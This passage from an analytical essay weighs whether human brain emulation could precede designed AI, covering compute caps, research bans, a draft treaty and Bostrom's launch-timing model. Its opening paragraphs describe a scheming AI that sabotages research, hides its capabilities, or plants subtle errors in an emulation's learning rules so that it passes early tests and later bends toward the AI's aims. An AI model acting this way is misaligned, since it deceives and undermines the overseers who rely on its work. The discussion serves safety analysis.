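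Carlsmith worries about AI that schemes, deliberately working against its developers to gain power. Such an AI could sabotage the research or hide how capable it is. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can check AI's work in experimental sciences such as neuroscience, because they have a good record of judging experiments. But that record comes from judging the work of colleagues who mostly wanted the research to succeed.

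Sabotage could be particularly hard to detect in an emulation. If slightly wrong learning rules can change someone's personality over several years, a scheming AI could introduce such an error on purpose. The emulation might pass every test in its first week, then gradually become more willing to do what the AI wanted while people relied on it to supervise that AI.

An honest AI might also mislead them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing research could, without any bad intentions, produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. The danger arises in tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, so that nobody notices the errors. The paper is about alignment research, but deciding whether an emulation still has its original's values after a year is a similar task.

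Haste would increase the risk. Shulman (2012) warned that gradual progress might yield productive but unstable or inhuman emulations before good ones, and that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs. A government that feared the halt was about to collapse would be tempted to use these flawed emulations anyway.

Even a faithful emulation might be less safe than the person it copies. Carlsmith points out that we are comfortable around other people largely because society can stop any one of them from taking over. An emulation put in charge of powerful AI might not face that check, and humans are not especially willing to let others shut them down or alter them.

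People who trusted AGI to build emulations could instead ask it to work on alignment directly, as Carlsmith recommends, which raises the question of why they would still need emulations. One answer is that building an emulation requires less trust, since scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one but have no safe superintelligence to compare a design with. The plan therefore makes most sense to someone with the coherent but fairly narrow view that people can control AGI but not superintelligence, and that AGI can't be relied on to solve that problem by itself.

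### Who would be satisfied

Under the plan, AGI comes first by design, so it doesn't satisfy people who want emulation to come first for its own sake. Only the variant that uses narrow AI could satisfy them, and it requires an earlier and probably longer pause.

For people who want human-derived successors, it may be the best option. They could have emulations within a few years of AGI, perhaps within their own lifetimes. After the halt ended, they would still depend on designed AI taking direction from people, because the emulations could not compete with it.

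People who want emulations for safety get what they want only if AGI itself is not the main danger and the halt lasts until the emulations have done something useful.

Neither of these last two groups has to support stopping AI today, since an immediate pause would delay the AGI that they want to do the science. But they do have a reason to support measures that would make it possible to stop at AGI, and to want those measures in place beforehand, because negotiations could take a few years and superintelligence could arrive in that time. They are also taking a considerable risk, because if AGI arrives and the halt fails, superintelligence may follow before anyone has emulated a mouse brain, and it will then be too late to choose the longer pause.

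## What a pause would have to forbid, and whether it would spare emulation

People who want emulation first, and who don't trust a halt that begins only after AGI, need a pause that starts soon and lasts until an emulation is ready. On the dates used earlier, the pause would have to hold designed AI back from about 2035 until between 2048 and 2098. Some of the policies that politicians and campaigners describe as slowing AI could not last that long, and others would stop emulation too.

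### Delays, ceilings and compute caps

A short delay between generations of AI is the easiest policy to accept and the weakest. Suppose companies would otherwise release a new generation every six months, and AI would surpass humans in nine years. A compulsory three-month wait after each generation would extend the nine years to thirteen and a half, or less if researchers kept working during the wait. Designed AI would then surpass humans around 2040, about eight years before the earliest date for a human emulation.

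A capability ceiling forbids AI above a set level of capability, however developers build it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose one in the United States by outlawing AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cheaper training doesn't help developers evade a ceiling, so in principle it could last for decades. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so regulators might not discover a violation until the forbidden AI exists.

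A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Regulators can estimate that number in advance, and large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so models trained under a fixed cap keep improving.

### How fast a compute cap weakens

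The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. It cites a 2024 study for an efficiency gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess for that gain, about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

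Suppose that an AI's capability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. On Epoch AI's best guess, the product now grows 5 × 10 = 50-fold a year. If a cap froze compute at today's level, it would grow only tenfold a year, and developers would need 1.7 years to make the progress they now make in one. The nine years until AI surpasses humans would become about fifteen. More generally, if efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a cap multiplies the wait by

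log(5g) / log(g)

The table gives the result for several values of *g*. Its last column shows how long it takes before a model that once needed 10^24 operations needs only 10^22. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until AI surpasses humans under a cap (nine without one) | Years until 10^22 operations do the work of 10^24 |
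|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 22 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 15 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 13 | 1.2 |

If the yearly gain is tenfold, the cap holds designed AI back only until about 2041. The cap lasts until 2048, the most optimistic date for a human emulation, only if the gain is about threefold or less. Governments could set the cap below today's largest training runs, but at tenfold yearly gains each tenfold cut adds only one year.

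A cap might last longer than this, because freezing compute could also slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over a decade. In runs of about 10^15 operations, however, the innovations tested for the paper gave a combined gain of only about eightfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

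This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, which a cap would not restrict. One source of better data is the output of a larger model, which developers can use to train a smaller one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If powerful models stayed in use during a pause, developers could keep training smaller models on their outputs.

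MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months, which is much faster than Epoch AI's best guess. A regulator needs to consider both how soon small groups could reproduce today's best AI and how soon developers under a compute cap could surpass it. The estimate is better evidence about the first, because it concerns capability levels that some model has already reached.

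### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a research ban too

Yudkowsky and Soares want to limit hardware and also ban research into more powerful and efficient algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, on their book's website, they recall that a single 2017 paper made today's large language models practical. If another such discovery let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to police home computers and would probably fail.

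They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they expect a ban on publishing new ones to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The percentage is a guess. If it held for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, about 70 would continue their research, without normal funding or large computers. A government that broke the ban in secret could employ many more.

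According to the formula, a cap on compute would hold designed AI back until 2048 only if efficiency gains were no more than about threefold a year, which is below Epoch AI's best guess but within its range. To hold it back until 2098, a research ban would have to cut those gains to about 26 per cent a year. That is a very large reduction, and one secret breakthrough could undo years of it. Still, a cap combined with a research ban looks like the most plausible way to stop designed AI for decades, since each makes up for the other's main weakness.

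### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for combining them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the text of a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, presented the proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Because nobody can predict capabilities before training, the limits count operations:

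- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the training, and developers may use only techniques on an official list.
- Below 10^22, developers need no approval.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could still use these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

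To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was running. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods of spreading training across many small sites, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The treaty's technical body could exempt other activities it considered safe, even those above 10^24 operations.

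The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. None of these conditions involves emulation. If they were met in fifteen years, the halt could end well before anyone emulated a human. That would probably satisfy people who want emulations only for safety, but not people who want human-derived successors.

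Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their plan does not exist. They also warn that secret government projects might escape detection, and that a new kind of AI that needed far less computing would escape the limits on chips. Because the plan lets people keep their chips, a country that abandoned the treaty could move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI.

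Their plan is also dated, because it mainly controls the training of new models. They warn that once AI can do much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use existing models. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. As of December 2026, AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A treaty signed now would need inspectors who could tell whether someone was using a permitted model for forbidden research, which is much harder than spotting a large training run.

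### Would emulation be legal under the draft?

The draft would allow most of the laboratory work, including slicing brains, building microscopes and growing neurons in dishes. Software that traces neurons through images is a specialised scientific tool, so it falls under the protection for particular applications. With an efficient method, tracing a whole human brain might take about 10^24 operations. That equals the limit for training, but the limit does not apply to running software that has already been trained. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do the job in about two years, and a monitored facility could do it much faster.

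A pause that leaves emulation legal might still slow emulation research. Working out how neurons learn may require AI close to AGI, and Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before it can automate AI research. Emulation researchers could therefore be left without the AI that would help them most.

Running an emulation raises bigger difficulties. One emulation may need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mainly for their memory. That is at least 600 times as many as anyone could use without monitoring, so every emulation would run in a declared facility under inspection. The world has enough chips to run one, since tens of millions exist.

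Inspectors would then have to decide whether a running emulation counts as AI in training. The draft agreement defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which plainly includes an emulated person. It defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, by gradient methods "or other search/learning methods". An emulation that can learn changes the strengths of its synapses all the time. It is unclear from the text whether these changes count as optimisation, and a lawyer could argue that they are simply part of living.

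If it does count, the emulation would soon be illegal. At 10^18 operations per second, the lower of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, it would pass 10^22 operations in less than three hours and 10^24 in twelve days. At their higher estimate of 10^22 per second, it would reach the upper limit in under two minutes. On a strict reading, the draft would let an emulation with frozen synapses run indefinitely, because it would not be in training. But that emulation could not form memories, and hardly anyone wants one like that.

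Inspection methods create another obstacle for emulation. Training today's AI requires much faster connections between chips than running it does, so the draft lets inspectors slow the connections to make large-scale training impossible. But an emulation's chips have to synchronise every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. With slow connections, the emulation might not run at human speed, or at any useful speed.

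The ban on better AI chips would also keep emulations expensive, because their cost of about $40,000 an hour depends mainly on hardware. Designing special chips for emulation might not avoid the ban, because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware made for other purposes that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

Finally, regulators could restrict the science itself. The notes to the draft agreement list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that regulators might restrict if the work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, but they made it broad because a treaty that covered only today's methods would encourage researchers to look for other methods, which from their point of view include emulation.

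A capability ceiling would be even worse for emulation. A faithful emulation matches human cognitive performance by design, so if courts treated it as an AI system, the ban that Sanders and Casar propose would apply to it as soon as it worked. The draft treaty would at least allow emulation an exemption, though either the United States or China could veto that exemption.

### Telling an emulation from neuromorphic AI

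Officials who granted such an exemption would have to make sure nobody used it to build neuromorphic AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition suggests two tests for a finished system. An emulation's inner workings have to match those of a brain, so its makers should be able to trace the wiring back to a scan. If it is a copy of a particular person, it should also remember things that only that person knew. Neuromorphic AI would normally fail both.

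Regulators could also ask what the engineers had adjusted the model to do. A ban on all fitting would stop emulation researchers, who have to fit their models to measurements of real neurons. But they don't need to reward a model for writing good software or winning at games, so a law could allow fitting to biological data and forbid training on tasks. This would have exposed the hobbyists' game-playing flies, which relied on training.

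An unfinished project is much harder to classify. Because of technology coupling, AI companies could use what a laboratory learns on the way to an emulation, so inspecting the laboratory's software would not be enough. Under the draft, regulators could class the work as controlled research, which scientists may do if officials can monitor and review it. They could also place American and Chinese auditors inside projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Keeping the learning rules secret would reduce the danger further, but it would slow a small field that depends on sharing results.

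The owners of a genuine emulation might also speed it up, make thousands of copies, or edit it to be more intelligent, until it became the kind of superhuman mind that the treaty exists to prevent. An exemption would need to limit these changes. Lawmakers could probably write a pause that spares emulation, but they would have to do it deliberately, and the inspectors would need to understand neuroscience as well as AI.

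### Emma the Emulation

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a ban on stronger AI that leaves emulation legal. They use the story to raise ethical questions, not as a forecast. In the late 2030s, AI causes crippling cyberattacks, drone wars and economic turmoil, and governments respond by banning systems more advanced than GPT-7, the leading model of 2030. Companies keep improving models of that size, which become essential to the economy but never reach AGI. By 2080, after decades of progress in brain imaging and computing, emulation has become the most promising route to AGI. It is legal because the research does not involve models more advanced than GPT-7.

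The company OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. It scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and averages the scans to make Emma, who is barely coherent at first. Her makers adjust her by trial and error, for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, until she can think clearly. They then test her in simulated situations, erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and change her until her goals suit them. Eventually they sell her services to the public and prepare special versions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

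The story favors the pause by assuming that decades of improvement at GPT-7's size never produce AGI. Over forty years, even a yearly doubling in efficiency would multiply what developers could get from a fixed amount of computing by about a trillion. For the assumption to hold, progress without larger models would have to nearly stop by itself, or governments would need a research ban that the story does not mention.

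Emma's training would also be hard to do under the draft treaty's limits on chips. One stage gives her about ten million years of experience in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would require running a million emulations at once. With 20,000 chips each, they would need 20 billion chips, 200 times as many as the world may have at the end of 2027.

Emulation comes first in this world, but few people who want it first would be pleased with the result. Emma is not a copy of anyone, and Bradley and Saad describe uploading individual people as still a large technological leap away. She also doesn't have the values of someone her makers already trusted. They shape her goals by testing and correction, much as developers do with designed AI, so the main safety argument for emulation hardly applies to her. A regulator using the tests above would probably class her as closer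 to neuromorphic AI, because her makers adjusted her to perform well. The law in the story spares emulation only because emulations start out weaker than GPT-7, and when Emma passes the official benchmarks for intelligence, the law requires only more safety tests.

Those tests are a large part of what Bradley and Saad object to. They list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including destroying earlier versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her about where she is, and making her work without pay or free consent. A law that treats emulations as dangerous products may require treatment that would be criminal if done to a person, but a law that treats them as people may not allow their makers to find out whether they are safe. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems. Anyone who agrees and still wants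 emulation first would need an even longer pause on designed AI, because the pause would have to outlast the delay to emulation.

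## What a pause lasting decades would cost

Even a pause that spared emulation would delay the good that designed AI might do. On the dates used earlier, emulation would need a pause of 13 to 63 years to arrive first. If AI would otherwise surpass humans in 2035, a 25-year pause would delay that until 2060. The greatest loss would probably be medical, because superintelligent AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and people who died during the pause would miss this.

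### How many people would die waiting

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That makes 62 million a year and roughly 1.5 billion in 25 years. At that rate, about 800 million people would die during a 13-year pause and about 3.9 billion during a 63-year pause. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because the world's population is ageing.

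The death toll of a pause includes only people whom AI would have saved. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year. At that rate, some 6 million of today's 8.3 billion people would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. The other 56 million who now die each year would live, so AI would save 1.4 billion people over 25 years. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone instead, the expected number saved falls to 1.1 billion. That number is lower still if the cures reach only some countries, or only the rich.

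Slow clinical trials would not reduce the number of preventable deaths much. If cures took ten years to reach patients, they would arrive in 2045 without the pause and in 2070 with it. The pause would still cause 25 years of preventable deaths, but they would begin ten years later.

Going ahead also puts lives at risk. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.3 billion people, so if its probability is 17 per cent, the expected number of deaths equals 25 years of preventable deaths. If the probability is higher, a 25-year pause that removed the risk completely would, on average, save more lives than it lost.

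### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest version of his model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, they have 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

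(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 97 per cent limit depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. When a commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the model to mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only under what conditions life expectancy goes up, and that it ignores many things that matter.

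People can also launch later, after safety researchers have reduced the danger. Let *m₀* be today's yearly risk of death, 1/40 in the model, and *m₁* the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let *r* be the rate at which safety work shrinks the chance of catastrophe (a cut of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105). Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch as soon as the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

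(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. When the risk is 50 per cent, a year of safety work lowers it by five percentage points, while only 2.5 per cent of people die waiting. At 19 per cent, another year lowers it by less than two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

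The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's own table gives 14 years instead of 31, but that is a misprint, which a reader spotted. Bostrom's formula gives 31. Most of the delays are short, because fast safety work soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow safety work makes waiting nearly pointless. Waiting several decades is best only if the danger is extreme and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily.

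The recommended delay can also depend on assumptions about what people value. Take a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, for which the basic model recommends launching at once. If people care 3 per cent less about each year of their lives than about the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for much less while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the model again recommends launching at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years. These changes support Bostrom's advice not to focus on the exact numbers.

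### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk would be 50 per cent if it were launched today. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, 70 per cent a year for the next few months, 25 per cent for a year after that, and then 5 per cent again. The best policy in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists.

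His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then taking care before using it at full scale. In many of his scenarios, people who could also choose when AGI arrives would choose an earlier date.

A pause meant to let emulation come first is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom advises. It stops AI development before AGI, when he expects safety research to be less productive, and it lasts for decades. It also ends when neuroscientists finish an emulation, regardless of what safety researchers have found by then. In another version of his model, people test the AI as they go, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The plan to stop at AGI and have the AGI build the emulations fits his advice much better, provided the halt is short.

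### What emulation-first would have to be worth

Bostrom's model includes gains in safety but places no value on who the successors are. It treats a launch that leaves human-derived minds in charge the same as one that leaves everything to designed AI, as long as the people alive today live equally long and well. Someone who wants human-derived successors can use the model's result to see how much people alive today would lose from a long pause, and decide whether they would accept that loss.

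Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent a year. Launching after eight months, the best delay, gives each living person an expected 1,121 more years. Waiting 25 years cuts the risk to 1.4 per cent, but in the model 46 per cent of people die before the wait ends. Each person's life expectancy is then 757 years, which is 364 years, or about a third, lower than with the best delay.

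Even then, the pause might not produce an emulation. In the simple race model used earlier, with AI about 10 years away, a 25-year pause raises emulation's chance of coming first from 8 per cent to 44 per cent. To justify the pause, getting emulation first would therefore have to be worth about 364 ÷ 0.36, or roughly 1,000 years of life for every person alive. That is nearly as much as the entire expected benefit to them of launching AI promptly, and few people value human descent that highly.

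But the model overstates how many people would die during a pause, because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but in a world of 8.3 billion people it means more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and face little risk of dying for decades. At something like the real death rate, about a fifth of people alive today would die in 25 years. The second column of the table uses that figure and lets the death rate rise slowly as these people age.

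| | Bostrom's death rate | Realistic death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay | 8 months | About 10 years |
| Expected years of life with the best delay | 1,121 | 1,210 |
| Expected years of life with a 25-year pause | 757 | 1,130 |
| Cost of the 25-year pause | 364 years | 80 years |
| What emulation-first would have to be worth | About 1,000 years | About 300 years |

The last row in the second column accounts for the extra chance that even a 10-year delay gives emulation. Losing 300 years of life per person is still a great deal, but it is about a quarter of what people could expect, and someone who cares deeply about humanity's successors might accept that loss. With the realistic death rate, the 25-year pause also gives people slightly more expected life than launching immediately, which gives 1,120 years.

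The effect of a 25-year pause on life expectancy depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the risk is 50 per cent now, the pause beats an immediate launch even with Bostrom's death rate, by 741 years to 700, although a nine-year pause would be better still. If the risk is 5 per cent, the pause shortens life expectancy by 565 years with his death rate and by about 190 with the realistic one. The effect also depends on safety research making progress during the pause. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent throughout, the pause would shorten life expectancy by about 200 years even with the realistic death rate.

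People who want emulations only for safety don't need to add anything to the model, because any work the emulations do to make AI safer already counts as safety progress. But in the example, ordinary research during the pause has cut the risk to 1.4 per cent before the emulations start work, so there is little risk left for them to remove. The case for waiting for emulations is stronger if researchers would make hardly any progress without them.

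### Who would bear the cost

People differ widely around these averages. A 20-year-old would very probably survive a 25-year pause and face a safer launch at 45, but few 80-year-olds would live to see it. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more reason to want AI soon, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, which makes the best launch date earlier. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds this doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives.

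Bostrom rejects the argument that, since a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, a pause that protects the young is fair. He suspects that extra years look less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are often ill and lonely, which advanced medicine might change. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

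People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This seems plausible for relatives who are alive now, but it leaves out grandchildren who haven't been born yet.

### Objections to counting only life-years

That omission angered many of Bostrom's readers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper looks only at people alive today and mainly at their well-being, while most people care about other things too. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end,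 and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that the view may be one part of a more plausible one, not the whole truth about ethics, and that it helps to work out what each part implies separately. Häggström had anticipated this defence and called it a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, complained that the paper states its surgery analogy without any "if". He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka and Bostrom can both be right, because a government can put its own citizens first and still regard human extinction as far worse than their deaths.

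One reader tested how the results would change if people had a modest concern for the future and would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic table. Many of those who want human-derived successors presumably have some concern for future generations, so the basic model probably does not describe what they want.

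Häggström also objects on grounds of consent, because he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told Kulveit that an analysis like his can inform whoever makes the decision, just as a patient can use a surgeon's estimate and still refuse the operation. That is true, but one patient's operation does not endanger everyone else. A long pause raises a problem of consent too, because some dying people would rather take the risk, and the pause would decide for them.

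### Counting people who do not exist yet

Person-affecting views judge an outcome by what it does to particular people, usually those alive now. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* gives one common principle: other things being equal, we may create people who would have good lives, but we don't have to. The principle is appealing because nobody who exists is worse off if we decline to create someone. One objection is that future lives could contain everything that makes our own worth living, such as joy, knowledge and love. Impersonal views count that as a reason to want those lives to exist.

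The loss is far larger on an impersonal view. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if everyone had a biological body. At that rate, a 25-year pause would lose about 10^22 lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same ratio, a reduction of less than three millionths of a percentage point would justify a 25-year pause. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom thought, people would instead have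 to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived. He quantified this trade-off in his 2026 model.

An impersonal view therefore supports a long pause only if the pause lowers existential risk overall. It might not, because an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or another disaster could occur during the pause. Bostrom adds that more advanced AI might have helped to prevent such disasters or to counter misuse of existing AI. He cites a simple rule that Binder derived in 2021 for weighing these background risks against the risk of launching. Under this rule, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch is no greater than the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity.

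Suppose again that the risk from AI is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The rule then gives a wait of about 29 years if the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and about eight years if it is 1 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure. One commenter guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters might have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, but thought that humanity would recover from nearly all of them within a thousand years. Such a disaster counts for much less than extinction on an impersonal view, but it might be about as bad on a person-affecting view, since it could kill most of the people now alive.

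The same background risks affect how much better a future shaped by human-derived minds must be to justify a pause. Over 25 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 2.5 per cent. If the pause did nothing for AI safety but raised emulation's chance of coming first from 8 to 44 per cent, that future would have to be at least 7 per cent better. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, it would have to be more than 80 per cent better. Someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks background risk is low can therefore accept a 25-year pause with only a fairly mild preference for human-derived successors, while someone who counts only the living needs a strong one.

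### Lost growth and the powers of enforcement

A pause would also make people poorer than they could have been. If better AI would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, the world would be about 22 per cent poorer after 25 years than without the pause. Some people expect AI to add far more, which would make the loss much larger. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and a general loss of hope, and that people who see no prospect of growth would fight harder over what there is.

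Enforcing the pause would take strong powers, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the dangers. One commenter replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. The comparison is reasonable for the first few years, but as algorithms improve, inspectors would have to check ever smaller computers. A research ban would also require governments to monitor what scientists write and share. Enforcement would therefore probably need to be more intrusive in the last years of a decades-long pause than at the start.

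If governments stopped companies but let their own armies continue developing AI, Bostrom expects more work on destructive uses, less openness and a greater risk of coups. A treaty that covered armies too would avoid this, but with development stopped everywhere, a temporary pause might become permanent. He describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each successive group has a personal reason to wait a few more decades. People who want emulations to come first might not mind a permanent pause much, since they would have what they wanted, but the cures would arrive only if emulations or ordinary scientists found them.

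### A surge when the pause ends

Hardware and algorithms may keep improving while AI development is paused. When the pause ends, developers could use all those improvements at once. Bostrom thinks this might be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to get used to AI of intermediate strength.

If the price of computing halves every three years, the same money buys about 320 times as much after 25 years. If a research ban also limits gains in the efficiency of algorithms to 26 per cent a year, the rate that would hold AI back until 2098 under a compute cap, those gains multiply to about 320 over the same period. A developer with an unchanged budget could then train a model with roughly 100,000 times as much effective computing as before the pause. Epoch AI's best guess is that companies need about three years to make a gain of that size at today's pace. After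 the pause they could make it in a single step, and governments would have to judge the result with little recent experience.

A ban on better AI chips would remove much of the surge, but it would also keep emulations expensive. If computing became 320 times cheaper, the cost of running one would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $125, less than the cost of a highly skilled employee. Useful emulations therefore require the same hardware progress that would make the end of the pause dangerous. The emulations would also have to deal with the surge soon after they arrived, as part of the second transition.

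A commenter objected that a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only with broad agreement that it was safe to continue. Such a pause would make the surge smaller, but it is harder to keep up for decades.

### What might soften the loss

Under the draft treaty described earlier, people would keep existing models and specialised medical AI. Ordinary medical progress would also continue. If all this steadily halved the death rate over the 25 years, about 1.2 billion people would die during the pause instead of 1.5 billion.

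Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But that is a weaker objection to a pause of 25 years than to one of two or three. He agrees that a treatment for ageing would greatly change how long it makes sense to wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now. Most people alive today could expect to live to see it, and no more of them would die during the wait than would die in less than ten years at current death rates.

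One reader criticised Bostrom for never estimating how likely such a treatment is without AGI, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. The criticism seems fair, since so much depends on that likelihood, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, as it would be under a long pause. Starting the pause later would also help, because doctors and biologists would have more capable AI to work with. This gives people who want emulation first a reason to let AI develop for as long as they think it safe.

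Those who believe in emulation might also hope to save some of the people who die during a pause. The brain of someone who died in 2045, if preserved well enough, might be emulated in 2060 or later. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the question of whether the emulation would be that person or only a copy. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why Bostrom had left preservation out. He answered that there is a reasonable chance that today's methods already work, and may have worked for decades, yet hardly anyone uses them. Even if one in every thousand of the 1.5 billion people who would die during a 25-year pause chose preservation, only about 1.5 million would have a chance of coming back.

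## Whether a pause lasting decades could be agreed and kept

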